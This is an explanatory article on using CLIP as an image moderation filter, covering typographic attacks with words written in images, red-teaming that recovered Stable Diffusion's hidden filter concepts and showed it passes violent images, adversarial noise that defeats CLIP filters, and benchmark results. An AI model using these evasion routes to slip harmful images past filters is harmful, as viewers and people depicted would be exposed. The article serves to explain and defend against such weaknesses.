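# CLIP as a Safety Filter: How Text in Images Defeats It and What Deployers Can Do

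## What CLIP does and why words in a picture matter to it

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) is a model that OpenAI released in early 2021. It turns an image and a piece of text into two lists of numbers of the same length, so that a program can measure how well they match. Earlier image classifiers chose from a fixed set of categories, and adding one meant collecting and labelling new examples. With CLIP, a developer can add a category by typing a description of it. This makes it easier to build software that screens images for sexual, violent or hateful content. *Towards Mechanistic Defenses Against Typographic Attacks in CLIP* (Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues, 2025) lists content moderation among the safety-relevant fields that have adopted the model. People also use the name CLIP for open reimplementations such as OpenCLIP.

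CLIP responds to in-image text, meaning words in the picture's pixels, such as a caption, a shop sign or a sticker. It sometimes responds to this text more strongly than to anything else in the picture. This results from how the model learns.

### Training on pairs

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained CLIP on 400 million images from the internet with their accompanying text. Their first model predicted captions word by word. It learned to recognise the categories of ImageNet, a standard test with 1,000 kinds of object, three times more slowly than a simpler model that ignored word order. Replacing prediction with the task of matching images to their captions made training another four times as efficient, and CLIP uses this matching task.

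Two neural networks do the work. An image encoder produces a list of numbers for each picture, and a text encoder produces one for each caption. Such a list is an embedding. The measure of agreement between an image embedding u and a text embedding v is their cosine similarity:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The numerator multiplies the two lists position by position and adds up the products. The denominator divides out the two vectors' lengths, so only their directions affect the result, which runs from −1 to 1. For the toy embeddings (3, 4) and (4, 3), it is 24 / (5 × 5) = 0.96; for (3, 4) and (4, −3), it is 0. Real embeddings have hundreds of entries, and a photograph and its caption typically score only around 0.3.

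Each training step takes a batch of N image-caption pairs and computes the cosine similarity of every image with every caption. Radford and colleagues set N to 32,768, which gives a grid of more than a billion scores, of which 32,768 belong to true pairs. For image i the loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce, is

loss(i) = −log [ exp(s · c(i, i)) / Σⱼ exp(s · c(i, j)) ]

where c(i, j) is the similarity of image i and caption j, and s is a scale factor that training adjusts and that the researchers capped at 100. The fraction is the probability that the model gives to the right caption out of all those in the batch. When it is close to 1 the loss is close to 0. The same calculation then runs the other way, from each caption to all the images, and the final loss is the average of the two. Training nudges both encoders to lower it, which raises the similarity of matching pairs and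 lowers the rest.

The formula doesn't specify which features of a picture CLIP should use to match it with a caption, so any features that identify the right caption among 32,768 will work.

### Classifying with typed labels

Once trained, CLIP can sort images into categories it has been given no labelled examples of, which is called zero-shot classification. The developer writes a short text for each category, and the text encoder embeds these texts. CLIP then assigns the image to the category whose text embedding has the highest cosine similarity with the image's embedding.

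Take a photograph of an apple and three labels. The scores here are invented, but realistic in size.

| Label | Cosine similarity | Probability (scale factor 100) |
|---|---|---|
| "A photo of an apple." | 0.25 | 87.6% |
| "A photo of an iPod." | 0.23 | 11.8% |
| "A photo of a teapot." | 0.20 | 0.6% |

CLIP computes the probabilities with the same formula as in training. It multiplies each score by the scale factor, takes the exponential, and divides each result by the sum of all the results. If one score is 0.02 higher than another, the odds in its favor are about seven to one.

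The percentages always add up to 100. One of these three labels would score highest even for a photograph of a bicycle, because CLIP used in this way can only choose among the labels the developer supplied. The wording of the labels also affects accuracy. Radford and colleagues found that putting "A photo of a" before the bare category name raised accuracy on ImageNet by 1.3 percentage points, and that averaging over 80 phrasings added another 3.5. Their best model reached 76.2% on ImageNet without using any of its 1.28 million training examples, about as good as a well-known older network that had learned from all of them.

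### Why matching teaches reading

When people say that CLIP reads, they mean that a word in an image moves the image's embedding towards the embedding of that word as text. The training task rewards this whenever captions repeat what is printed in the picture. For example, if a batch contains forty book covers and the captions are mostly titles, the surest way to tell the covers apart is by the letters on them. An encoder that picks up those letters gets a lower loss than one that detects only that each image shows a book.

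Captions on the web often repeat words that appear in the image. In *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text*, Lin, He and colleagues (2023) ran text-recognition software on nearly two billion images from LAION-2B, a public collection of image-caption pairs that has been used to train OpenCLIP models. They found text in 54.6% of the images. About 60% of those images had captions that repeated at least one of the words exactly. Across the whole collection, about 15% of caption words also appeared in the image, or 30% when allowing for the software's misspellings.

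They then painted over the text and measured OpenAI's CLIP again. The average similarity between image and caption fell from 0.336 to 0.297. To control for the damage done by the painting itself, they also painted over patches that followed the text layout of other images, which lowered the similarity only to 0.326. The words therefore accounted for about 0.03. At a scale factor of 100, adding 0.03 to one label's score multiplies its odds against every other label by about 20. In the apple example, this would raise the score for "iPod" from 0.23 to 0.26 and its probability from 11.8% to 73%. The averages come from captions that already fitted their images, so they are only a rough guide to what a contradictory word would do.

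Training new models on chosen slices of the data gives more direct evidence. Lin and colleagues trained each model on three million image-caption pairs. The model trained only on images containing text was the best at matching rendered words but poor at recognising objects, with 7.1% accuracy on ImageNet against 22.8% for a model trained on images without text. The drop depended on captions repeating the text in the images. When every image contained text but no caption repeated any of it, accuracy was 19.3%, close to the 20.4% from a random sample. When the captions consisted entirely of words visible in the image, accuracy fell to 1.2%. With such captions, the encoder can lower its loss by matching words, and it learns little about the scene.

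The LAION figures are partly circular, because the collection's makers used OpenAI's CLIP to discard pairs with a similarity below 0.28. A model that can already read text favours pairs whose captions copy the words in the image. Lin and colleagues therefore also examined CC12M, a smaller collection whose makers selected pairs by rules, without CLIP. In CC12M, 37% of images contained text, and the exact overlap with caption words was 6%, less than half of LAION's. So web captions do repeat words visible in images, though LAION exaggerates how much. Radford and colleagues report that digitally rendered text is also common in OpenAI's own training data.

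They also report that CLIP handles sentences rendered as clean print well but is weaker on handwriting. It correctly classifies only 88% of the handwritten digits in MNIST, an old and easy test, and a simple statistical model working on raw pixels does better. The researchers searched the training data for images resembling those digits and found almost none. This weakness does not make handwriting harmless to a filter.

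### The mislabelled apple

Goh, Olah and colleagues published the first demonstration in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* in March 2021, two months after CLIP was announced. While studying individual units inside the image encoder, they had found many that respond to one concept in several forms. One unit responded to photographs of spiders, drawings of Spider-Man and an image of the word "spider". Another responded to both piggy banks and a string of dollar signs. If a picture of a thing and its written name activate the same unit, anything that relies on that unit's output has little basis for telling them apart.

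Alec Radford, who developed CLIP, was the first to notice that it was learning to read, and he suggested looking for attacks that exploited this. The team stuck handwritten labels with the wrong names on several household items and had CLIP classify photographs of them. The labels often changed CLIP's answer. In the best-known case, reported in The Decoder's *OpenAI discovers AI neuron previously known only from humans*, CLIP classified an apple as an iPod because of a handwritten note on it that read "iPod".

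OpenAI called these typographic attacks when it announced the work, and the term is still in use. A typographic attack places words in an image so that a model judges the image by the words instead of the scene. Earlier ways of fooling image classifiers usually required software to compute a special pattern, but OpenAI noted that this one needs only a pen and paper. The same mechanism can operate without an attacker, since a joke caption or a brand name on a bag is also text in an image.

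Handwritten notes on a few objects do not give a rate, so the team automated the test. They printed a chosen text at eight fixed positions on 1,000 ImageNet photographs and counted a success when the top category changed to the intended one. In one example, a picture of a chihuahua went from 17.5% "Chihuahua", its highest-scoring category, to 83.7% "pizza". The success rates in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* varied a good deal with the text:

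| Text added | Intended category | Share of pixels changed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| trash | waste container | 7.6% | 95.4% |
| shark | great white shark | 8.3% | 62.2% |
| meow | Siamese cat | 8.4% | 46.5% |
| $$$ | piggy bank | 7.0% | 36.4% |

Without any added text, the same system classified 74.2% of images correctly. The team had searched for texts that worked well, so the rates in the table are not what an arbitrary word would achieve. They also come from one mid-sized version of CLIP. Still, the last two rows matter for anyone who runs a filter, because they show that added text can work through association with a category, without matching its name. "Meow" is not the name of a cat breed, and dollar signs do not spell "piggy bank".

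Later work traced the effect to a small set of attention heads, which carry information from one part of the image to another, and found that the effect is stronger in some models than others. The weakness was still measurable in 2026, when Iranmanesh and Liu (*Not What You Asked For*) placed printed stickers in a simulated home where a robot relied on CLIP to recognise objects. The stickers misled the robot in 67.8% of 59 test episodes.

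### Missed harm and false block

A content filter usually computes a score for each image and flags the image if the score is above a threshold. A missed harm (false negative) is a violating image that the filter lets through, and a false block (false positive) is an acceptable image that it flags. Text in the image can cause either error. An innocuous word may lower a violent picture's score below the threshold, and an alarming word may raise a harmless picture's score above it.

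When a filter misses a harmful image, the first people harmed are those who see it, some of whom may be children. If the image shows real abuse, or is shared without the consent of the person in it, that person is harmed most, and is harmed again each time someone views it. The operator of the service may face legal trouble and lose users or advertisers.

A false block harms the person who posted the image. A photographer loses a sale, a clinic can't share its illustrated advice on breast examination, or a journalist can't share a picture from a war. Their audience misses the image too, and the operator has to pay staff to handle any appeals it allows. False blocks are probably easier to overlook than harmful images that get through, because viewers can report an image they see, but usually only the sender knows that an image was blocked.

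Lowering the threshold catches more violations but also blocks more acceptable images, and the trade-off depends on how rare violations are. Suppose 10,000 of a million uploaded images break the rules. A filter that flags 90% of those and 2% of the acceptable ones will miss 1,000 violating images and block 19,800 acceptable ones, so more than two thirds of the images it flags will be acceptable. An operator can learn very little about the filter's effect on users from the 90% detection rate alone.

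Wrong flags can also affect some groups more than others. To test CLIP for bias, Radford and colleagues had it classify 10,000 photographs of faces using a label set to which they had added terms such as "criminal", "thief" and "animal". CLIP gave a non-human label to about 14% of the images of Black people, against less than 8% for every other group. It gave a crime-related or non-human label to 35% of the images of children aged three to nine, but to only 4.3% when the researchers added the label "child". Because the labels were chosen to provoke bias, these percentages don't measure the error rate of a working moderation filter. They do show that a wrong flag may result from the developer's choice of labels, and that omitting one label can put most of the errors on a particular group.

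## Choosing how CLIP will decide: four filter designs

To turn CLIP's image embedding into a decision, a developer has to choose what to compare it with and how high the score must be before the filter blocks the image. Four open filters show the main ways of doing this: Stable Diffusion's safety checker, Q16, LAION's NSFW detector ("not safe for work", which here mostly means sexual content) and the MultiHeaded classifier. All four leave CLIP's image encoder unchanged, so an operator can compute an image's embedding once and run several filters on it with almost no extra computation, provided they use the same version of CLIP. For the same reason, words in the image can affect all four filters by changing the embedding.

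### Fixed concepts with thresholds

In August 2022, Stability AI publicly released Stable Diffusion, a model that produces images from written prompts, with a checker that examines each image before the user sees it. The developers chose 17 sensitive concepts, computed the CLIP text embedding of each, and gave each its own threshold. If an image's similarity to any concept exceeds that concept's threshold, the user gets a black square instead. Matching one of three further "special-care" concepts doesn't block an image by itself, but it makes the checker stricter about the other 17.

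Hugging Face (2023), a company that hosts open models, publishes the checker's code. Its rule is:

flag the image if cos(u, cₖ) − tₖ + a > 0 for at least one k from 1 to 17

where a = 0.01 if cos(u, sⱼ) − rⱼ > 0 for at least one j from 1 to 3, and a = 0 otherwise

Here u is the image embedding. Each sensitive concept has an embedding cₖ and a threshold tₖ, and each special-care concept has an embedding sⱼ and a threshold rⱼ. Adding 0.01 to every score has the same effect as lowering all 17 thresholds by 0.01.

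If an image has a similarity of 0.24 to a concept whose threshold is 0.22 (both numbers are invented), the difference is 0.02. This is above zero, so the checker flags the image regardless of its similarity to the other 16 concepts. At a similarity of 0.215, the difference would be −0.005 and the image would pass. If that image also matched a special-care concept, the checker would add 0.01 to the difference, bringing it to 0.005, and flag the image.

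These margins are small. Lin and colleagues found that when words in a picture repeated its caption, they raised the similarity by about 0.03 on average, more than the 0.02 that decided the first case. But separate thresholds let the checker match an image to none of its concepts, which fixes one weakness of the apple classifier described earlier. That classifier had to assign one of its labels even to a bicycle.

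People set the thresholds by judgement. Boykis (2022) remarked of the code that content safety was still a very human task despite the deep learning around it. A code comment in Bumblebee, a library that reimplements the checker, describes each threshold as "hand-engineered".

Hugging Face also included a setting that starts at 0 and that operators can raise to make the filter stricter. But when an image matches a special-care concept, the code replaces the operator's value with 0.01 instead of adding 0.01 to it. An operator who had raised the setting to 0.02 would therefore filter special-care images less strictly than all others. The same file has a second version of the rule for models in the ONNX format, where the setting affects only the special-care test and not the tests for the 17 concepts. Lowering the 17 thresholds directly avoids both problems.

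The developers published the concepts only as embeddings, to spare users explicit text. Rando, Paleka and colleagues (2022), in *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*, recovered the words by embedding long lists of candidates and looking for a similarity of 1. They matched 15 of the 17 exactly and came close on the other two. After releasing the paper, they learned of a list in one of LAION's repositories that confirmed the result. The thresholds were between 0.18 and 0.22. All 17 concepts referred to sex or nudity, and the three special-care concepts referred to children.

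None of the concepts covered violence or gore, and Rando and colleagues found that the checker let such images through, including violent images of children. Developers who relied on it as a general safety filter had no protection against these images and no documentation of the gap.

This design suits deployers who have no labelled images. They can add a concept by typing a phrase, though choosing its threshold still means looking at many images that score above and below it. The filter covers only the concepts on its list, so an auditor should ask for that list first.

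### Learned prompts

The embedding of the typed word "violence" may not be the best reference point for telling violent pictures from peaceful ones. A developer who has some labelled images can start with the embeddings of typed words and improve them through training.

The Q16 filter, which Schramowski, Tauchmann and Kersting (2022) introduced in *Can Machines Help Us Answering Question 16 in Datasheets*, uses labelled images to learn the two prompts it compares each image with. Its name refers to the sixteenth question in a questionnaire for documenting datasets, which is whether any of the data might offend, insult, threaten or cause anxiety. According to Qu, Shen and colleagues (2024) in *UnsafeBench*, a comparison of image filters, training starts with the embeddings of two ordinary sentences, such as "This image is positive" and "This image is negative". It then adjusts those embeddings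 step by step to bring labelled images closer to the prompt that matches their label. The resulting embeddings, called soft prompts, need not correspond to any sentence a person could type.

To classify a new image, Q16 picks the closer prompt:

flag the image if cos(u, p₋) > cos(u, p₊)

where p₋ is the negative prompt and p₊ the positive one. If all the embeddings have length 1, this is the same as testing whether u · (p₋ − p₊) is above zero. The whole verdict therefore depends on how far the image lies along a single direction in CLIP's space. The rule has no threshold, but an operator can add one by requiring a minimum gap between the two similarities.

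The labels came from the Socio-Moral Image Database (SMID), which contains 2,941 images that 2,716 people had rated from morally bad to morally good. Schramowski and colleagues used the 962 images with an average rating below 2.5 as inappropriate examples and the 712 with a rating above 3.5 as counterexamples. They trained on nine tenths of these images, tested on the rest, and repeated this ten times. Their best version classified 96.3% of the images correctly. Of the images it flagged, 95% were inappropriate (its precision), and it flagged 97% of the inappropriate images (its recall).

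For comparison, a conventional network, ResNet50 trained on ImageNet, reached between 78% and 85%, depending on how much data it had seen and how much of the network was retrained. The same type of network with CLIP's training reached 90.6%, so much of CLIP's advantage seems to come from its 400 million image-text pairs.

The 96.3% figure overstates how well Q16 would work on a live service, though. The labels leave out the 1,267 images with ratings in the middle, and a live service receives many pictures that people would rate neutral or disagree about. The ratings also determine what counts as harm. SMID covers concepts such as discrimination, degradation and exploitation, and Qu and colleagues concluded that sexual content falls outside Q16's scope. Schramowski and colleagues add that what the filter labels "inappropriate" may mainly reflect the people who made and rated the images. They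 also designed Q16 to flag images broadly and have a person check the results, a step that is lost when an operator uses it to block uploads automatically.

### A classifier on the embeddings

A third option drops the text encoder. The developer collects images, labels them acceptable or violating, and trains a small classifier on their embeddings. In its simplest form, a linear probe, the classifier computes

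score = w · u + b

where training sets the weights w and the constant b. With the version of CLIP in Stable Diffusion's checker, an embedding has 768 entries, so the probe has 769 numbers to learn, and fitting them takes little computing. Q16's rule has the same form, with w = p₋ − p₊ and b = 0. The difference lies in where training starts: Q16 begins from two meaningful sentences, whereas a probe knows nothing about the categories except what the labelled images teach it.

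LAION, the organisation behind the LAION-2B collection, built its NSFW detector this way. It added a small neural network on top of CLIP instead of a single layer of weights, so the boundary between the two classes can curve. LAION trained this network on part of its earlier LAION-400M collection and has used the detector to score images in its collections for NSFW content. Qu and colleagues say it mainly detects nudity and sexual content.

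Operators can label the training images according to their own policy, even if nobody can put that policy into a short phrase. A clinic's site and a dating app, for example, could train different classifiers on the same embeddings. However, people have to look at violating images to label them, and they have to label again when the policy changes.

### Several heads

The MultiHeaded classifier runs five linear classifiers, or heads, on one CLIP embedding, one each for sexually explicit, violent, shocking, hateful and political images. A moderator can therefore see which category triggered a flag, which a single score wouldn't show. An operator can give each head its own threshold, send violent images to a reviewer while blocking sexual ones, or switch off the political head. When a user appeals, the operator can also say which rule the image appeared to break.

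Qu and several of the same colleagues made this classifier for an earlier study of text-to-image models. They trained it on 800 labelled AI-generated images, which is enough to fit linear heads but too few to cover much of the variety within five kinds of harm.

| Design | Example | What the developer supplies | What it covers | Known use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed concepts | Stable Diffusion's safety checker | Concept words and a threshold for each | Sex and nudity | Screening generated images |
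| Learned prompts | Q16 | Rated images and two starting sentences | Broad moral harm, but not sexual content | Documenting datasets, labelling images in research |
| Classifier on embeddings | LAION's NSFW detector | Labelled images | Mainly sex and nudity | Scoring LAION's collections |
| Several heads | MultiHeaded | Labelled images for each category | Five categories | Estimating how much of a public dataset is unsafe |

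### The designs on the same images

The developers of these filters tested them on different images, so we can't tell from their figures which works best. For UnsafeBench, Qu and colleagues tested all four on the same set of images. They also used that set to test NudeNet, a nudity detector that doesn't use CLIP, and three vision-language models (VLMs), which take an image and a written question and reply in text.

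The researchers used 158 phrases for unsafe content to search for real images in LAION-5B and AI-generated ones in Lexica, an online gallery. The phrases came from 11 categories in OpenAI's policy for its DALL·E image generator. Two of the researchers labelled the 12,932 results, and a third decided where they disagreed. After discarding images they couldn't classify, they had 6,098 safe images and 4,048 unsafe ones.

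Their agreement was moderate, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.47. Kappa measures how far people agree beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. If chance alone produced agreement on half the images, a kappa of 0.47 would mean people agreed on 73.5% of them. A filter can't be expected to match the labels much better than trained people match each other, so small differences between filters on this collection mean little.

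The table reports F1 scores, which combine precision P and recall R as 2PR / (P + R). A filter with a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 0.5 scores 0.64, because F1 is closer to the lower of the two values. A dash marks a category that Qu and colleagues judged outside the filter's scope.

| Filter | Sexual | Shocking | Violence | Hate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion's safety checker | 0.785 | – | – | – |
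| Q16 | – | 0.784 | 0.648 | 0.533 |
| LAION's NSFW detector | 0.738 | – | – | – |
| MultiHeaded | 0.757 | 0.749 | 0.426 | 0.292 |
| GPT-4V (a VLM) | 0.847 | 0.839 | 0.738 | 0.423 |

On sexual images, the hand-set thresholds did at least as well as either trained classifier. The subject of the image mattered more than the filter's design. Averaged over the filters that covered each category, scores were close to 0.8 for sexual and shocking images but below 0.5 for hate, harassment and self-harm (the paper's introduction gives below 0.6, but its detailed scores support the lower figure). Nudity looks much the same everywhere, but hatefulness may depend on a symbol, a target or a caption, and both Q16 and GPT-4V missed some neo-Nazi and anti-Semitic symbols.

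Two filters with similar F1 scores can make different mistakes. In the hate category, Q16 missed 30.6% of the violating images and wrongly flagged 16.6% of the safe ones, while GPT-4V missed 14.4% and wrongly flagged 42.5%. If a service received a million images, 10,000 of them hateful, Q16 would catch 6,940 of those at these rates and block about 164,000 acceptable images. GPT-4V would catch 8,560 and block about 421,000. Real uploads would probably produce fewer false blocks, since Qu and colleagues found even their safe images by searching for unsafe content. But 40% of their images were unsafe, far more than most services receive, so F1 scores from their dataset are a poor guide to precision in ordinary traffic.

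Training data clearly affected the results. MultiHeaded, which was trained only on generated images, scored 0.533 on generated violence and 0.247 on real violence. The gap was wider for political images, at 0.744 against 0.209. LAION's detector, which was trained on images from the web, scored higher on real sexual images (0.783) than on generated ones (0.678). Stable Diffusion's checker also did better on real images (0.833 against 0.727), although it is meant to screen generated ones.

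#### Prompts or a probe

Those filters differ in training data as well as design, so a fairer comparison holds the data fixed. Qu and colleagues trained their own soft prompts and small classifiers on 80% of UnsafeBench, using the same version of CLIP for both. They also adapted LLaVA, an open VLM, to the same images.

On the remaining 20%, the classifiers reached an F1 score of 0.859 and the soft prompts 0.687. LLaVA got 0.844, and GPT-4V, without any training on these images, got 0.717. With suitable labelled data, a small classifier on CLIP performed about as well as LLaVA, a far larger model.

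The classifiers did not perform reliably on other images. On SMID they scored 0.365, while the soft prompts scored 0.623. On the 800 images behind MultiHeaded, however, the classifiers scored 0.654 and the prompts 0.500. The soft prompts also led on three further collections, but the paper describes these as images of pornography, self-harm and violent behaviour, with no safe images among them. A filter that flagged everything would get a perfect score there. The evidence doesn't show that either design is better in general, but it suggests that an operator who trains a classifier should test it on held-out images from a different source, because a good score on images like the training data can hide much worse performance on others.

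#### What a VLM added

GPT-4V had the highest overall score of the three VLMs, 0.709, against 0.559 for InstructBLIP and 0.549 for LLaVA before its extra training. It also covered all 11 categories, which none of the CLIP filters did. Its score varied with the wording of its instructions. It scored 0.61 when the researchers only asked it to classify the image as safe or unsafe, and up to 0.71 when they included the definitions.

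Classifying 1,000 images with GPT-4V cost about $20 and took 50 minutes. At that rate, a million images would cost $20,000 and take nearly five weeks if processed one after another. The models tested all date from 2023, and prices and speeds have changed since. Newer VLMs may well have a larger lead in accuracy, so an operator shouldn't reject them based on these numbers.

The VLMs were also more resistant to deliberate interference. Qu and colleagues took images that a filter had classified correctly and added faint noise, computed from the filter's weights to reverse its answer. With the most effective method, all four CLIP filters misclassified almost every altered image, while LLaVA still classified 71% of the real images and 59% of the generated ones correctly. Random noise of the same strength had almost no effect on the CLIP filters. The attack requires access to the model's weights,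 but anyone can download the common versions of CLIP, so choosing one of these designs over another offers little protection.

### Commercial tools in 2026

A more recent paper, *Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models* (Giakoumoglou, Schinas and Papadopoulos, 2026), tested the finished moderation products ShieldGemma, OpenAI's Moderation API and Amazon Rekognition. The researchers produced images with five open generators, using ordinary news captions and harmful rewrites of them. Eight people labelled 1,500 of the images, with at least four votes on each. The researchers then compared those labels with each product's verdicts at a threshold of 0.5. Each cell gives precision and then recall, in percent.

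| Type of harm | ShieldGemma | OpenAI | Rekognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexually explicit | 10.0 / 20.1 | 98.2 / 30.4 | 64.7 / 70.7 |
| Violence and gore | 59.3 / 37.2 | 93.4 / 68.6 | 93.7 / 63.4 |
| Self-harm | 9.4 / 58.5 | 93.3 / 14.9 | 17.5 / 64.9 |
| Hate speech | 22.4 / 56.0 | 3.5 / 4.3 | 100.0 / 6.8 |

Hate is among the hardest categories, as it was in UnsafeBench, although the tools and images are different. This is partly because ShieldGemma and OpenAI's service have no hate category, so the researchers used the highest score from any category those tools did have. None of the three tools detected harmful stereotypes, a fifth category, better than chance. Human raters also agreed less on hate and stereotypes, with a kappa of about 0.6 for each, compared with at least 0.8 for the other three categories.

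OpenAI's service caught only 14.9% of the violating self-harm images, yet its AUC was 0.95. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen violating image gets a higher score than a randomly chosen acceptable one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The service ranked the images in nearly the right order, but most of the violating ones scored below the threshold of 0.5. Sexual images were similar, with a recall of 30.4% and an AUC of 0.92. In both categories, a lower threshold would catch many of the missed images but also block more acceptable ones. Giakoumoglou and colleagues conclude that the limitations persist at every threshold, which is true of stereotypes but not of these two categories. An operator should set the threshold using labelled images from their own service before deciding that a tool can't detect something.

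These are complete products, so their results don't measure CLIP itself. A buyer should ask the supplier which image encoder the product uses, because an encoder trained like CLIP may share its sensitivity to written words.

### Q16 as a labelling tool

Researchers still use Q16, often together with NudeNet, because Q16 leaves out sexual content and NudeNet detects little else. They usually call an image unsafe if either filter flags it. This can only raise recall, but it also blocks every safe image that either filter would have blocked alone. In Qu and colleagues' test, the pair reached an F1 score of 0.665 over the categories the two filters cover.

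In *ShieldCLIP*, Poppi, Cappelletti and colleagues (2026) used this rule to label training images for a safer version of CLIP. They had introduced the idea with an earlier model, Safe-CLIP. To build it, they had a language model rewrite harmless captions of real photographs around a harmful concept, then generated images from the rewritten captions. They trained the model to move the embeddings of the generated captions and images towards those of the harmless originals. This is meant to make systems built on CLIP, such as image generators, less likely to produce harmful output.

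Safe-CLIP treated everything generated in this way as unsafe. For ShieldCLIP, Poppi and colleagues labelled captions and images separately and found that at least one of the two was safe in 47.7% of the generated pairs. For example, a caption about fraud can produce a picture of an ordinary office. ShieldCLIP moves only the items labelled unsafe and keeps the rest in place.

The labels are therefore important, but in a check of 1,000 generated pairs, people agreed with only 81% of the image labels that Q16 and NudeNet had assigned. The evaluation used the same two filters. On a standard set of risky prompts, they flagged 38.1% of the images from an early version of Stable Diffusion, 21.8% when Safe-CLIP replaced its text encoder, and 3.5% with ShieldCLIP. Any kind of harm that both filters overlook would be missing from both the training labels and the final score. Poppi and colleagues also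 used a separate classifier, LlavaGuard, and human judges, which makes the improvement more credible than the 3.5% alone would.

Despite their names, Safe-CLIP and ShieldCLIP only produce embeddings and don't decide whether an image is safe. An operator who put one of them underneath an existing filter to make it safer would probably weaken it. Their training moves the embedding of a pornographic image towards that of a harmless one, so the image's similarity to "nude" should fall, and a checker that depends on that similarity would be more likely to let the image through.

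## Using CLIP to clean training data

Developers also use CLIP to choose the image-caption pairs that new models learn from. The web supplies tens of billions of candidates, and a person who looked at 50 billion pairs for one second each would need almost 1,600 years. CLIP scores how well each image matches its caption, so that developers can drop poor matches, and its embeddings let classifiers tag images that may be unsafe. Text in images distorts the matching scores, and this can affect the encoders that later filters depend on.

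### How LAION assembled its dataset

LAION-5B is a public collection of 5.85 billion links to images, each with a caption. Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (2022) built it from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They looked for images with alt text, which a web page can supply to describe an image for people who can't see it, and used that text as the caption. They discarded captions of fewer than five characters and image files smaller than 5 kilobytes. Then they computed the cosine similarity between each remaining image and its caption.

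An English image-caption pair stayed in the collection if its CLIP score was at least 0.28. The cut-off was 0.26 for other languages and for captions whose language the software couldn't identify. This step removed about 90% of the 50 billion candidates. The English part, LAION-2B, has 2.32 billion pairs and is the collection that Lin and colleagues searched for text.

The data left after filtering were good enough to reproduce CLIP. Schuhmann and colleagues trained an encoder on LAION-400M, which has as many pairs as OpenAI's training set, and it classified 62.9% of ImageNet images correctly, compared with 63.3% for OpenAI's model of the same design.

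To tag offensive images, LAION ran Q16 and its own NSFW detector, which flagged 3% of the images, or about 175 million. LAION left these images in the collection and published the tags so researchers could study them and users could decide what to exclude. It tried to remove illegal images, using CLIP embeddings to find them. Schuhmann and colleagues warned that the tags were too unreliable to produce a truly safe subset, and they recommended the collection for academic research only. Researchers still label training images with such classifiers, as Poppi and colleagues did for ShieldCLIP in 2026.

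### How displayed captions pass the cut-off

An image can match its caption because it shows what the caption describes or because it displays the caption's words. The similarity score combines both. Lin and colleagues found that images without text in LAION-2B scored 0.322 on average, about 0.01 lower than images with text. Caption words in an image add about 0.03 on average, so an image that would otherwise score 0.26 could reach 0.29 and stay in the collection.

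Many images would have passed the filter without their text, since their average score stayed above the cut-off after the researchers painted over the words. The text matters most for pairs near the cut-off and for images that show little else, such as a plain book cover or a slide.

Raising the cut-off doesn't solve this, because some of the highest-scoring pairs score well because of text in the image and are among the least useful for training. Lin and colleagues grouped pairs by how much the score changed when they painted over all the text, then trained a small encoder on three million pairs from each group. The pairs whose scores fell by at least 0.3 had originally averaged 0.376, far above LAION's cut-off, but the encoder trained on them reached only 0.9% accuracy on ImageNet. The pairs whose scores rose had originally averaged 0.319, and the encoder trained on them reached 18.1%.

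To see how common such pairs are, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *T-MARS*, sorted 500 random LAION pairs by hand. Text in the image matched the caption in about 40% of them, and in about 20% the text was the only part of the image that matched. The higher figure of 54.6% from Lin and colleagues also counts text unrelated to the caption.

T-MARS proposes a fix called Text Masking and Re-Scoring. Software locates the text in each image without reading it, which takes about a tenth of the computing that reading would. It covers the text with the average colour of the surrounding pixels, and CLIP scores the covered image against the original caption. The researchers then drop the lower-scoring half of the image-caption pairs and train on the rest, using the original images with their text visible.

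They compared this with a simpler rule that reads the text and removes a pair if five consecutive characters match the caption. The table shows how much of each type the two methods kept from the 500 pairs.

| What matches the caption | Share of the sample | Kept by the simpler rule | Kept by T-MARS |
|---|---|---|---|
| The scene (no text in the image) | 46.7% | 99% | 67% |
| The scene (unrelated text in the image) | 9.8% | 89% | 71% |
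| Both the scene and the text | 19.1% | 22% | 48% |
| Only the text | 20.7% | 8% | 7% |
| Neither | 3.7% | 100% | 29% |

Both methods removed nearly all the pairs in which only the text in the image matched the caption. T-MARS kept more than twice as many as the other method of the images that also showed something useful, such as a wine bottle with "vintage" on its label. It also discarded a third of the ordinary photographs without text, because their captions described them poorly.

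The benefit outweighed the loss of those photographs. Maini and colleagues trained encoders for the same number of steps on different selections from 64 million LAION image-caption pairs. The encoder trained without further filtering reached 26.3% accuracy on ImageNet. Keeping only the half with the highest ordinary CLIP scores lowered accuracy to 25.7%, while the simpler rule raised it to 29.1% and T-MARS raised it to 32.5%.

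They also tested T-MARS on DataComp, a competition in which entrants filter a fixed pool of image-text pairs from the web and train a standard model on what they keep. With a pool of 128 million pairs, T-MARS reached 33.0%, compared with 27.3% for the best filter based on CLIP scores alone and 23.0% for LAION's rules. Combining T-MARS with a second filter raised the result to 33.8%.

In a smaller controlled experiment, the same researchers added artificial image-caption pairs of each type to a training set. Pairs whose caption matched only the text in the image reduced accuracy about as much as pairs with the wrong image. Pairs whose caption matched the scene improved accuracy by similar amounts whether or not the image contained text. So the harm seems to come from captions that describe only the words in the picture.

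### Training without text

These accuracy figures measure how well an encoder recognises objects in ordinary photographs, not whether it has become harder to mislead with words. Cao, Zhang and colleagues at Apple (2023) measured both in *Less is More*. They used 1.1 billion image-text pairs from internal and public collections, excluding LAION for licensing reasons. About 40% of the images contained text.

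They trained encoders on four versions of the data for the same number of steps. To test the encoders, they printed a wrong category name on each of ImageNet's 50,000 evaluation images, choosing one that is easy to confuse with the correct category. A picture of a duck might carry the word "goose".

| Training data | Accuracy on ordinary images | Accuracy with a misleading word |
|---|---|---|
| All 1.1 billion pairs | 68.7% | 35.7% |
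| A random 0.7 billion | 68.2% | 35.7% |
| All pairs, with text blurred | 68.3% | 45.8% |
| The 0.7 billion pairs without text | 70.8% | 68.8% |

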